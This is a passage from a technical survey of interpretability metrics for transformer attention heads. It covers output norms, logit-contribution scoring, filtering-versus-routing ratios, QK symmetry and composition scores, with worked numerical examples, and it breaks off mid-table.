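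Attention sinks are a likely source of constant output. With a causal mask, a fixed start token has the same stream vector in every text. A head that puts 95% of its attention on that token at almost every position writes 0.95 W_OV x_1 at those positions, plus a small amount that depends on the text. The constant term distorts the score little if W_OV x_1 is short, but it isn't short for every sink.

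The mean should come from many different texts. If a head copies a text's topic from one position to all later ones, its output hardly varies within that text, so subtracting the text's own mean would remove the content the head delivered. Averaging over prompts for a single task has a similar drawback. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) measures a head's importance by replacing its output at the final position with its mean over a set of reference prompts and recording how much the correct answer's lead over the alternative falls. If a head writes the same necessary signal on every reference prompt, the replacement preserves that signal and the head looks unimportant.

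Deleting a head's constant output can still change how later layers behave, because they were trained with it present. The corrected norm estimates how much a head's output varies with the text, so it is closer to a measure of routing than of importance.

### Finding heads that deliver almost nothing

If a head's output is small, removing it should do little damage. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared six scores:

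- **Attention weights:** the average weight on the first token, and the average entropy of the rows.
- **Value vectors:** the norm of the first token's value, and the average norm over all tokens.
- **Head outputs:** the norm of the output at the last position, and the average norm over all positions.

They used each score both raw and divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, giving 12 score functions. The division matters because the scale of the scores varies with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

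For each input, they zeroed out the outputs of all heads beyond a threshold and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could zero out while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, and repeated this on two tests of common sense.

| Test | Share removed using first-token weight | Share removed using the best other score |
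|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |

The average output norm relative to the layer was usually the best score. On MMLU, it ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. First-token weight did especially badly on the OLMo models. In one of them, it allowed only 1.7% of heads to be removed, compared with 19% for the output norm.

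The table overstates the gap somewhat, because the last column uses whichever of 11 scores did best in each model, while the middle column has only one score. For three models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report the relative output norm on its own. It let them remove 8.6% of heads on average, compared with 2.6% for first-token weight, so the output norm still does better when the same score is used for every model. In the same three models, taking the norm after W_O instead of before it gave an average of 8.3%, with worse results in two models and better results in the third.

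The threshold for output norm also needed less adjustment from test to test. To flag 15% of heads in one OLMo model, the threshold for first-token weight had to be 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on PIQA. The threshold for relative output norm stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 on all three tests.

The scores mostly identify different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. First-token weight flagged fewer than 19% of the heads flagged by any value or output score, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

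These percentages don't mean that one could permanently delete 12% of a model's heads. The set of removed heads changes with every input, and the tests require only a single prediction, not a long generated text. The experiment also doesn't subtract the mean output, so a head that writes a large constant counts as active even if it routes nothing.

### When dot products mix length and direction

In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) compared head outputs directly. For each BERT head, they recorded the output at all 128 positions of a text and took the dot product of every pair of outputs. The resulting "context similarity matrix" compares one head's outputs at different positions, not the outputs of different heads.

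They did not divide by the lengths of the vectors, so the score is

‖a‖ × ‖b‖ × cosine(a, b)

Two vectors of norm 10 at an angle of 60 degrees have a dot product of 50, while two identical vectors of norm 1 have a dot product of 1, even though the first pair is less alike. Halevi and colleagues present this mixture of alignment and size as informative, because long vectors have more influence on later layers. But a high dot product can come from similar content or just from long vectors.

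This affects one of their main findings, that each head's high-similarity pairs tend to share a single token, which differs from head to head. One unusually long output vector would produce the same pattern, because its length raises its score with every output that points in a similar direction. In their published example for head 8, five of the eight listed pairs include position 109, which holds the word "airport". Two of those pairs match it with "airport" at positions 1 and 117, but the list does not pair 1 with 117. If the shared word alone explained the similarity, we would expect that pair too. A long vector at position 109 would explain the missing pair, but so could differences in direction.

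Halevi and colleagues also found that more than 33% of high-similarity pairs fell within one sentence. They take this as evidence of learning, because each text has three or four sentences. But the chance level is higher when sentences differ in length. With sentences of 64, 32 and 32 tokens, 37.5% of random pairs would fall within the same sentence.

Reporting cosines and lengths separately would settle most of these doubts, but the cosine still needs the mean correction. If every output has a shared component of norm 10 and a perpendicular deviation of norm 1, the average cosine between outputs is about 0.99 even when their deviations are unrelated.

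### Scoring what a head writes towards an answer

The norm of a head's output measures the total size of what the head writes, regardless of direction. In the IOI task, a name mover and a negative name mover could have the same norm even though they write in opposite directions. Distinguishing them requires measuring each head's output along a chosen direction.

The model computes the logit of a token y by taking the dot product of the final stream with a vector u_y. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, apply the same vector to each contribution:

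φ_ij = u_y · (A_ij W_OV x_j)

Here y is the correct answer. The measure is meant to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question requires understanding and not just copying. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki", the name that answers the question. In the illustration, one head gives the relevant word an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing towards "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3.

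Their method, LOCOS, adds up φ over the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution of the same number of tokens elsewhere in the text. In an example with illustrative numbers, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. The rest of the text therefore contributes an average of 12/2,988 × 58.3 = 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Without the subtraction, a head that favours the answer regardless of the passage would also score highly.

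To test the ranking, they disabled the top 50 heads and measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones on NoLiMa, a benchmark for this kind of retrieval. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| How to choose the 50 heads | Match after disabling them |
|---|---|
| Attention to a token that the model then copies, scored on a copying task | 0.292 |
| The same, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
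| Attention to the relevant passage, minus the average elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the match at 0.358 or above. LOCOS clearly did best, but more than half of its advantage over the copying test on the same benchmark did not come from measuring what heads write. The method in the third row makes the same comparison between passages as LOCOS but uses only attention weights, and it lowers the match from 0.337 to 0.148.

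Across the six models that Gema and colleagues tested, LOCOS beat this attention-only version in three and roughly equalled it in two. The attention-only version did better in the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, where disabling the top 20 heads by attention reduced the match to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by LOCOS. Including the OV matrix therefore makes the ranking more reliable across models, but doesn't improve it in every model.

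Gema and colleagues checked whether they were just disabling any head that promotes the answer. Disabling heads that promote it mainly from outside the relevant passage had little effect. Disabling the top LOCOS heads left arithmetic and recall of known facts close to normal. They disable a head by replacing its query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depends on the content of the destination. This leaves the values and the OV matrix intact, so the test shows that the model needs these heads to attend to the right place.

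It is less clear whether combining direction and size improves on direction alone. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, multiply a head's push towards a classification by a measure of how close its output is to the resulting stream. They tested this combined score in one model that detects malicious prompts, removing six heads at a time. When they chose heads using correctly detected attacks, removing those picked by the combined score lowered F1 (a measure of detection accuracy) by 0.014, against 0.009 for those picked by direction alone. When they chose heads using correctly accepted prompts, the drops were 0.009 for the combined score and 0.015 for direction alone.

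Measuring along u_y also assumes that a head's output reaches the final prediction directly. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) objects that this measurement ignores the other heads in the layer and what the stream already contains. The measurement also ignores what later layers do with the output. For example, the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit work through later heads, so their direct effect on the prediction of "Mary" could be close to zero.

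Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching, which restores one head's output in a run without the relevant passage and measures the change in the prediction. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Patching can detect effects that pass through later layers, while LOCOS can detect a head even if other heads would compensate for its absence.

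## Measuring the rule by which a head selects its sources

An attention pattern shows which sources a head selected on one text. The selection rule lies in the scores that the QK matrix produces, and researchers describe the rule by splitting those scores into simpler parts.

### Mutual and directional scores

Jamil and Kapadia use the coarsest split, into "filtering" (F) and "routing" (R). If z_ij is the score that destination i gives source j, then

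F_ij = (z_ij + z_ji) / 2 and R_ij = (z_ij − z_ji) / 2

F is symmetric (F_ij = F_ji). R is skew-symmetric (R_ij = −R_ji), so its diagonal is zero. The ratio of their Frobenius norms is ρ = ‖R‖ / ‖F‖.

The ratio ρ measures how one-sided a head's matching rule is, so "routing" here has a narrower meaning than the movement of content between positions. A duplicate-token head moves a signal from one copy of a word to another, but the two copies match equally well in either direction, so ρ would be low. An induction head's query for "Aunt" matches a key for "preceded by Aunt", and the match fails if the two tokens swap roles, so ρ would be higher.

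Across 1,776 heads, the median ρ was below 0.7 in the GPT-2 models, about 0.7 in BERT and 0.39 in Pythia-410M. Only 48 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 Large and 17 of the 384 in Pythia had a ρ above 1. Jamil and Kapadia conclude that filtering dominates routing in standard attention.

### Identical attention, different ratios

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves. For example, scores of (1, 0) and (6, 5) both give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. But ρ compares scores from different rows, so adding 5 to every score in one row changes ρ but not the attention weights.

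| Score matrix | ρ | ρ after subtracting each row's mean |
|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 0 | 0 |
| [[6, 5], [0, 1]] | 0.50 | 0 |
| [[1, 3], [3, 1]] | 0 | 0 |
| [[1, −3], [3, 1]] | 3.0 | 0.90 |

For [[6, 5], [0, 1]], F is [[6, 2.5], [2.5, 1]] and R is [[0, 2.5], [−2.5, 0]]. Their squared norms are 49.5 and 12.5, so ρ is √(12.5/49.5) = 0.50. The attention is exactly the same as for [[1, 0], [0, 1]], where ρ is 0.

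Real models contain such row constants. GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector to every key, which adds the same amount to every score in a row. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that this bias has no effect on attention. Editing it would change a ratio computed from the model's actual queries and keys, but would not change a single prediction. (With rotary encoding, the bias no longer cancels, because the model rotates it by a different amount at each source.)

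A constant that is the same in every row adds only to F. Suppose the scores average zero and F and R are equally large, so ρ is 1. Adding the same constant to every row, as large as the root-mean-square score, lowers ρ to 0.58. Large constants that differ between rows and average zero push ρ towards 1.

The scores that the causal mask discards cause a second problem. The matrices [[1, 3], [3, 1]] and [[1, −3], [3, 1]] differ only in the upper-right score, which the mask discards, so they give the same causal attention, yet their ratios are 0 and 3. In general, one can make the scores between different positions purely symmetric or purely skew-symmetric by choosing the values of the masked scores.

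Jamil and Kapadia split the unmasked scores because they regard the mask as a constraint outside the learned rule. They also trained a model in which the scores between different positions are skew-symmetric by construction. With layer normalisation, it reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 31.1, compared with 27.9 for a standard model of the same size. Causal attention can therefore work fairly well with almost no "filtering" between positions.

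They support the ratio with an ablation in GPT-2 Large. Removing R raised perplexity from 14.1 to 985, while removing F raised it to 12,034. But removing R replaces each visible score with the average of that score and a masked one, and removing F replaces it with half their difference. Both ablations therefore use masked scores, which the model normally ignores. Changing only the masked scores would leave the intact model's perplexity at 14.1 but could change the perplexity after either ablation.

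### What centring repairs

Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts from each score the mean of the scores that the same destination can see:

E_ij = z_ij − (mean of z_ik over all k ≤ i)

Taking the logarithm of each attention weight and subtracting the row's mean logarithm gives the same result. Two heads with identical attention therefore have identical centred scores, even if their raw scores differ by a constant in each row.

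In a bidirectional model such as BERT, where every position is visible, centring makes ρ depend only on attention. In a causal model it doesn't, because E_ij exists only for j ≤ i and has no counterpart E_ji to compare it with. Lee also defines a version centred over all positions, which has an entry for every pair of positions but still includes masked scores, so the last two matrices in the table still differ after centring. Setting the masked entries to zero doesn't help, because each visible score between different positions then splits equally between F and R, and ρ measures only how large the diagonal is.

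Centring also changes what ρ means. For example, it turns the symmetric matrix [[2, 0], [0, 0]] into [[1, −1], [0, 0]], which raises ρ from 0 to 0.58. If every row has the same centred scores, as in a head that only attends to a sink, ρ is exactly 1. Sinks can have very large centred scores. In one Llama-3.2-1B head that Lee plots, the centred score averages 6.1 for the first position and 1.5 for a token's attention to itself.

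For a bidirectional model, one can reasonably drop the sink's row and column, centre the rest, and then compute ρ. For a causal model, every version of ρ that uses the whole table depends on something besides the attention.

### Symmetry in the weights

One can also split the QK matrix itself to test whether two vectors would get the same score if they swapped roles. Because this tests the rule itself, it doesn't matter that the mask prevents some of those comparisons in practice.

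O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, measured the symmetric part's share of the squared norm in 9,512 heads from 14 models. For random query and key weights, the expected share is 1/2 + 1/(2d), or 0.5007 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to a ρ of almost exactly 1. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of heads had a larger symmetric share than expected for random weights.

The chance level on text can be much lower. Suppose a head with random QK weights scores stream vectors whose pairwise cosine is typically c. Then z_ij and z_ji have a correlation of c², and ρ will be near √((1 − c²)/(1 + c²)), which is 1 for unrelated vectors and 0.69 when c is 0.6. A median of 0.7 on text could therefore come from similarity between the vectors, without any learned preference for symmetry. O'Desky's result is better evidence that training favours symmetric rules.

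The type of training also matters. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measure symmetry by subtracting the squared norm of the skew-symmetric part from that of the symmetric part, dividing by the total and doubling the result, so chance is 0. Models trained to fill in missing words from both sides scored consistently higher than models trained to predict the next token. They attribute this to the weight updates, because when two tokens each help predict the other, the two updates are close to mirror images. However, the two measurements are not interchangeable, since Jamil and Kapadia's ratios on text don't show the same consistent advantage. BERT's median is well above Pythia's but only about as high as GPT-2's.

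Saponati and colleagues also measure directionality, which compares the total length of unusually long rows of the QK matrix with that of unusually long columns. They find more of it in next-token models. Unlike the symmetry score, directionality depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, so it can change without any change in the model's behaviour.

For models with rotary encoding, splitting the plain QK matrix into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts describes the rule only at offset 0, where a token attends to itself. If W_Q and W_K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the rule at offset 0 is symmetric. At an offset where the encoding rotates by 90 degrees, the rule becomes [[0, −1], [1, 0]], which is skew-symmetric. O'Desky measured both rotary models, Pythia-70M and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, at offset 0.

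When two vectors have components of the same sign along an eigenvector of the symmetric part, a positive eigenvalue raises their score and a negative one lowers it. O'Desky reports that Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues in one GPT-2 head were negative, and linked this to the head's suppression of repeated content. But O'Desky proves that, for almost any choice of weights, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues are negative. Every head in GPT-2 small has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, so the count can't be used to tell what a head learned. The positive and negative eigenvalues can still differ in size. By a measure based on size, the positive ones outweighed the negative ones in 57% of the 9,512 heads, the reverse held in 14%, and the rest were balanced.

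### How many patterns a rule contains

On text, Jamil and Kapadia's effective rank for R was 2.0 to 5.2 in the GPT-2 models and Pythia, and 3.8 to 6.2 in BERT, well below the values computed from the weights.

The singular values of a skew-symmetric matrix come in equal pairs because each directional pattern has both a source and a destination. A single pattern therefore has an effective rank of 2, the lowest possible value. In Pythia, the average effective rank fell from 3.92 in the first layer to 2.00 in the last.

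The texts were only 10 to 49 tokens long, which limits how many patterns could appear. Independent random scores would give an effective rank of roughly 5 for 10 tokens and 22 for 49, so the measured values are still low. But a sink or a set of row constants could cause these low values, because either can add one large pair of singular values, and effective rank divides the sum of the singular values by the largest. For example, singular values of 10, 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.4, which rises to 4 when the two tens are removed. Unless sinks and row constants are removed first, a low effective rank may mean only that one pattern is very large.

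Lee finds a similar concentration after centring the scores over all positions. In texts of 256 tokens, the 20 largest singular values account for 98% of the squared size of the centred scores. This figure still includes sinks and masked scores, and it covers F and R together.

### Interactions between pieces of weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes each weight matrix in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into a sum of subcomponents. This split is finer than dividing the QK matrix into two halves, which doesn't reveal what a head matches. Each subcomponent reads one direction V from its input and writes one direction U. Training favours subcomponents that are needed on few inputs and can be removed, in any combination, on all others.

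For each head, the QK matrix becomes a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

W_QK = Σ V_Q (U_Q · U_K) V_K^T

The number in the middle determines how strongly the two pieces interact, but the method has to adjust it in four ways before using it as a "static interaction strength".

1. It multiplies by the lengths of V_Q and V_K. Doubling U and halving V leaves the model unchanged but doubles the dot product, and this step undoes the difference.
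2. It rotates the directions to account for rotary encoding, which gives a separate strength for each offset. If U_Q and U_K are both (1, 0), the dot product is 1 with no rotation, 0 after 90 degrees and −1 after 180.
3. It fixes the sign. Reversing both U and V also leaves the model unchanged, so the sign of the dot product is arbitrary. The method gives each piece the sign of its average activation on tokens where the piece matters. This is the only step that uses text.
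4. It subtracts the head's mean strength over all pairs and offsets, and divides by the standard deviation.

The sign can mislead if a piece has strong activations in both directions, and the paper reports indications that some pieces do two unrelated jobs in this way. Each head has its own softmax, so differences in average don't matter. Differences in scale do, although the paper justifies the fourth step by saying that neither matters. For example, scores of (1, 0) give the first source a weight of 0.73, while scores of (2, 0) give it 0.88. Standardised strengths can rank pairs within a head, but a pair with a value of 5 in two heads doesn't necessarily affect their attention equally.

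The "data-dependent interaction strength" measures what a pair contributes to a particular score. It multiplies the rotated dot product by the query piece's input at the destination and the key piece's input at the source. It needs no correction for length or sign, because changes in either cancel out. The strengths of all pairs add up to the score, apart from a remainder that the decomposition doesn't capture.

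The static and data-dependent strengths can lead to different conclusions about the same pair. One query piece in layer 1 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and has a high static strength with a key piece for "it", which suggests that the pair detects phrases such as "it is". On real text, the data-dependent strength is also high when "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence, so the pair is a less precise detector than its best examples suggest.

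### The previous-token result

Head 1.1 of this model puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The paper traces this to query piece 316 and key piece 329, which matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The pair's static strength is high at short offsets and weak or negative at long ones, in head 1.1 and in several others. Since both pieces are active almost everywhere, their interaction contributes to nearly every score in a row of the attention matrix, and only its variation with offset can affect where the head attends.

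To check this, the researchers ablated query pieces on a set of prompts and measured the average attention at each offset. Removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The other ablations were indistinguishable from the baseline. In separate examples, subtracting only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the scores also removed the attention to recent tokens.

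The result is good evidence that the heads share a rule, even though the paper's comparison of their OV matrices suggests that they carry mostly different content. But the ablation doesn't isolate the pair, because removing query piece 316 also removes its interaction with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks. Piece 316 is also the largest query piece in the layer and almost always active, so an average over all tokens favours it over pieces that matter only occasionally. The subtraction does isolate the pair, but the researchers show it on selected prompts, and like the ablation, it measures attention rather than predictions.

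The decomposition is approximate. Randomly removing pieces classified as unimportant raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination of removals, the outputs were still moderately good after 20 steps but not after 160.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues leave the QK matrix whole and split the residual stream instead. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If feature f has activation a_f and direction v_f, the stream is the sum of all a_f v_f, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of a destination feature f and a source feature g:

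a_f a_g (v_f^T W_QK v_g)

The terms, including those for the bias and the error, sum to the score, apart from the constant divisor. Kamath and colleagues call them QK attributions.

These terms can show that a head applies several rules at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", some heads match a feature for "Mary" with one for "the token after Mary". The same heads independently match features for names of aunts and uncles with each other. The cross-terms are weak, so one matching rule is not enough to describe the scores.

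In another example, the model judges whether a banana is yellow. "Banana" and "yellow" features raise the scores of one group of heads and lower those of another, while "banana" and "red" do the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They also found that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix were mostly positive in the first group and mostly negative in the second. O'Desky's half-and-half rule does not account for this pattern, because it applies to the symmetric part of the QK matrix and not to the matrix itself.

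The two methods suit different questions. The pieces of weights are the same for every text, so researchers can look for likely interactions before running any examples, and the calculation explicitly includes rotary encoding. QK attributions need a particular text and depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the stream, but they use features that researchers can also trace through other parts of the model. There is no known correct answer in these models to check either method against, so the interventions are the main evidence for both.

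Kamath and colleagues list the terms by magnitude, and acknowledge that this doesn't explain the competition between sources in the softmax. A large term can have no effect on the attention if it adds the same amount to every source's score. For example, if one pair of features contributes 8 to every source, and another contributes 2 to one source and 0 to the rest, the first pair tops the list but only the second affects the attention. Lee's centring corrects this when applied to each term separately, by subtracting the pair's average contribution over all visible sources from its contribution to the source in question. With ten visible sources, the first pair gets 0 and the second gets 1.8. The same correction works for data-dependent interaction strengths.

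## Scoring which later heads read a head's output

Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream unless a layer actively removes it, so a later head can read what an earlier head added, even many layers later. They proposed the measure now called the Composition Score (CS), which uses only the two heads' weights to compare the directions the earlier head writes with the directions the later head reads.

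### The three scores

An earlier head's output can enter a later head in three places. At the later head's destination position, it changes the query. At a source position, it changes the key and the value. Let W_OV be the earlier head's OV matrix, and mark the later head's matrices with a prime. If the earlier head adds W_OV x to the stream, where x is the weighted average of the vectors it attended to, the later head's computation gains these terms:

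- **Query:** (W_OV x)^T W_QK′ x_j = x^T (W_OV^T W_QK′) x_j
- **Key:** x_i^T W_QK′ (W_OV x) = x_i^T (W_QK′ W_OV) x
- **Value:** W_OV′ (W_OV x) = (W_OV′ W_OV) x

CS is the Frobenius norm of the matrix product, divided by the norms of the two matrices that go into it:

CS(B, A) = ‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

A is always W_OV. B is W_QK′^T for queries, W_QK′ for keys and W_OV′ for values. The query term above contains W_OV^T W_QK′, which is the transpose of W_QK′^T W_OV, so the two have the same norm. But if you leave out the transpose on W_QK′, you get the key score mislabeled as the query score. However the code stores its matrices, you can check for errors safely by computing one of these terms directly from a query and a key, then comparing it with the matrix formula.

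In the "Aunt Sally" example, the previous-token head feeds the induction head's keys, so the key score is the relevant one. When two heads compose through values instead, they act like a single head with the OV matrix W_OV′ W_OV. For example, two previous-token heads in succession move content forward by two positions. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often see heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back.

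Earlier heads can supply both the query and the key of a later head at the same time, which adds a further term to the attention score. CS leaves this term out, because none of the three scores measures it.

### Computing CS without large matrices

The product BA is a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2 small, but it passes through two 64-dimensional bottlenecks. For keys, it is W_Q′^T (W_K′ W_O) W_V, and the part in brackets is only 64 × 64. Call that part M. The squared norm of any matrix P is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of P^T P, and a trace stays the same when one moves the last factor of a product to the front. This gives

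‖BA‖² = tr(M^T G M H), where H = W_V W_V^T

The matrices M and G depend on the type of composition.

| Composition | M | G |
|---|---|---|
| Query | W_Q′ W_O | W_K′ W_K′^T |
| Key | W_K′ W_O | W_Q′ W_Q′^T |
| Value | W_V′ W_O | W_O′^T W_O′ |

All of these are 64 × 64. The denominator works the same way: ‖W_OV‖² is tr(W_O^T W_O H), and ‖W_QK′‖² is the trace of W_Q′ W_Q′^T times W_K′ W_K′^T. Computing M takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with about 450 million for multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices. The saving is worthwhile because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with three scores each.

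In a model with rotary encoding, one has to choose an offset, insert its rotation between W_Q′ and W_K′, and report the query or key score for that offset. The value score needs no change.

### The chance level

To see what CS averages over, write it in terms of singular values. Let the earlier head have singular values σ_j with output directions u_j, and the later head have singular values σ_i′ with input directions v_i′. Yamagiwa and colleagues show that

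CS² = Σ_ij p_i′ p_j (v_i′ · u_j)²

where p_j is σ_j² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, and p_i′ is the same for the later head. Each set of weights sums to 1, so CS² is a weighted average of squared cosines. In GPT-2 small, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them.

Applying a random rotation to everything the earlier head writes simulates a pair of unrelated heads. Each u_j then becomes a random unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1 and are equal on average, so its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/d. Any weighted average of these squared cosines also averages 1/d. The root-mean-square of CS for unrelated heads is therefore 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

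The singular values don't affect this level, but they do affect how far individual scores stray from it. If each head has only one non-negligible singular value, CS is the absolute cosine between two random directions. It exceeds 0.05 about one time in six, so a score of 0.05 could easily be noise. If each head has 64 equal singular values, the average includes so many cosines that the standard deviation is only about 0.0004, according to a formula from Yamagiwa and colleagues. A score of 0.05 would then be overwhelming evidence of a relationship.

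Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes before they draw their diagram. Yamagiwa and colleagues do the same for a small model using 64 pairs of random matrices, then set negative results to zero and divide by the largest score. This makes the diagram readable, but setting negative results to zero hides scores well below chance, which suggest that the later head avoids the directions the earlier one writes. Dividing by the largest score also means that the boldest line in a diagram may be only slightly above chance.

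### How large weights dominate the score

In this example, an earlier head writes direction e1 with strength 10 and direction e2 with strength 1, and two later heads might read its output.

| Later head | Strength for e1 | Strength for e2 | Strength for e3 | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.0099 |

Every head here has norm √(10² + 1²) = √101. The first later head shares only e1 with the writer, so the product has norm 10 × 10 = 100 and the score is 100/101. The second shares only e2, so the product has norm 1 × 1 = 1 and the score is 1/101, or about 0.01. Both later heads share exactly one direction with the writer, so a measure that ignores weight size, such as the Projection Kernel, gives both pairs the same score. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the second score would fall below the chance level of 0.036, although the second head reads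 one of the writer's two directions exactly.

The maximum possible score also depends on the singular values. If two heads use the same 64 directions and all their singular values are equal, CS² is 64/64² and CS is 0.125, so this complete match scores far lower than the partial match in the first row of the table. For any pair, the maximum is the square root of Σ p_i′ p_i with both sets of weights sorted from largest to smallest. Dividing the score by this maximum helps with heads whose singular values are nearly equal, but it doesn't remove the emphasis on large weights. In the toy example, both later heads have a maximum of about 0.990, and the second still reaches only 1% of it.

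Whether the emphasis is a fault depends on what you want to measure. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the average squared length of its output when the inputs are spread evenly across all directions. If you want to know how strongly an earlier head could affect a later head's attention scores, a direction written with strength 10 and read with strength 10 should count for much more than one written and read with strength 1. A measure that treats them equally would score a connection too weak to matter as highly as a strong one.

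The emphasis misleads in several situations:

- **Uneven inputs.** Real stream vectors strongly favour some directions. Suppose the input that triggers e1 has a typical size of 0.1 and the input that triggers e2 has a typical size of 20. The earlier head then writes 1 along e1 and 20 along e2. The first later head receives 10 × 1 = 10 and the second receives 1 × 20 = 20, so the order reverses.
- **Constant output.** If the earlier head writes the same large vector at every source position, it adds the same amount to every score in a row of the later head, and the softmax cancels it. The key score still counts that vector in full.
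- **Large directions that nobody reads.** Add a direction e4 with strength 100 to the writer. The first later head still receives exactly what it did before, but its score falls from 0.99 to 0.099 because the writer's norm has grown.

CS also doesn't capture sign. Reversing the sign of W_O leaves CS unchanged, but a key signal that attracted attention would then repel it. A high key score alone therefore doesn't establish that a head performs induction, which requires tokens to match themselves. Elhage and colleagues checked for matching separately, using eigenvalues. For their induction heads, the eigenvalues of the key-composition term were overwhelmingly positive, as matching requires, which a large norm doesn't guarantee.

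### What happens in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five highest-scoring pairs for each type of composition and sorted the 4,096 terms of CS² by size. In most of the 15 pairs, roughly ten to a hundred terms made up most of the total. In four pairs, the total was spread over more terms. Choosing the highest-scoring pairs exaggerates the concentration, because a pair can only get a very high CS if its weight is concentrated in a few directions, so the typical pair may look different.

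A score that rests on few directions isn't necessarily spurious. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on the IOI circuit, which found high scores between S-inhibition heads and name movers even with only a few singular directions. The signal "avoid John" may need only a few directions.

Differences between layers make scores harder to compare. The likelier cause of CS working poorly is that the singular values become more or less even with depth, and more even singular values lower the maximum score. QK matrices have more even singular values in the middle layers than in the early ones, and OV matrices have more even ones in the middle layers than in the late ones. Matrix norms also change with depth. The norm of the QK matrices is large in the first layer and then shrinks, while the norm of the OV matrices grows. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspect that this is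 one reason CS works poorly, but size alone can't be responsible, because multiplying a whole matrix by a constant changes the score's numerator and denominator equally.

Many of the highest scores involve early-layer heads with no known role in the IOI task, and the value scores from layer 1 to layer 11 are high. Yamagiwa and colleagues object that such long links obscure the flow from layer to layer. That objection is weak by itself, because a head in layer 11 can read what a head in layer 1 wrote. The stronger objection is that concentrated singular values could give some of these pairs top scores even if the match between them is unremarkable.

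For value composition, they also find that the score tends to fall as its denominator rises, with a rank correlation of −0.386 over the 9,504 pairs. They interpret this as large norms suppressing the score. The e4 example shows one way this could happen, when a head's norm grows through directions that later heads don't read. But depth could produce the same correlation, because late heads have larger OV norms and may differ from early heads in other ways. Whatever the cause, the correlation is a good reason not to compare raw value scores across the whole model.

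### Why folding in layer normalisation changes the score

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before a head reads the stream. Let x̂ be the vector after the mean subtraction and the division, and let D be the diagonal matrix of learned factors. Leaving out a learned bias that this step also adds, the head computes its key as

W_K (D x̂) = (W_K D) x̂

One can therefore replace W_K with W_K D and set all the factors to 1 without changing the key or any prediction. Researchers call this folding and also apply it to W_Q and W_V. The learned bias goes into the head's own bias, which CS ignores.

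Folding changes CS because it changes the matrices whose norms the formula uses. Suppose the first later head from the example has factors of 0.1 for e1 and 10 for e3. Its stored weights read e1 at 10 and e3 at 1. After folding, they read e1 at 1 and e3 at 10. The product with the writer now has norm 10 × 1 = 10, so the score drops from 0.99 to 10/101 = 0.099 even though the model hasn't changed.

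A second routine preprocessing step removes the part of W_O that adds equally to all coordinates. Later components can't read that part, because each one subtracts the mean coordinate. Without this step, that part still contributes to the norm of W_OV, and so to the denominator of CS.

The effect is large in GPT-2 small. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 highest scores for each type of composition, before and after both steps.

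| Composition | Pairs in both top-20 lists |
|---|---|
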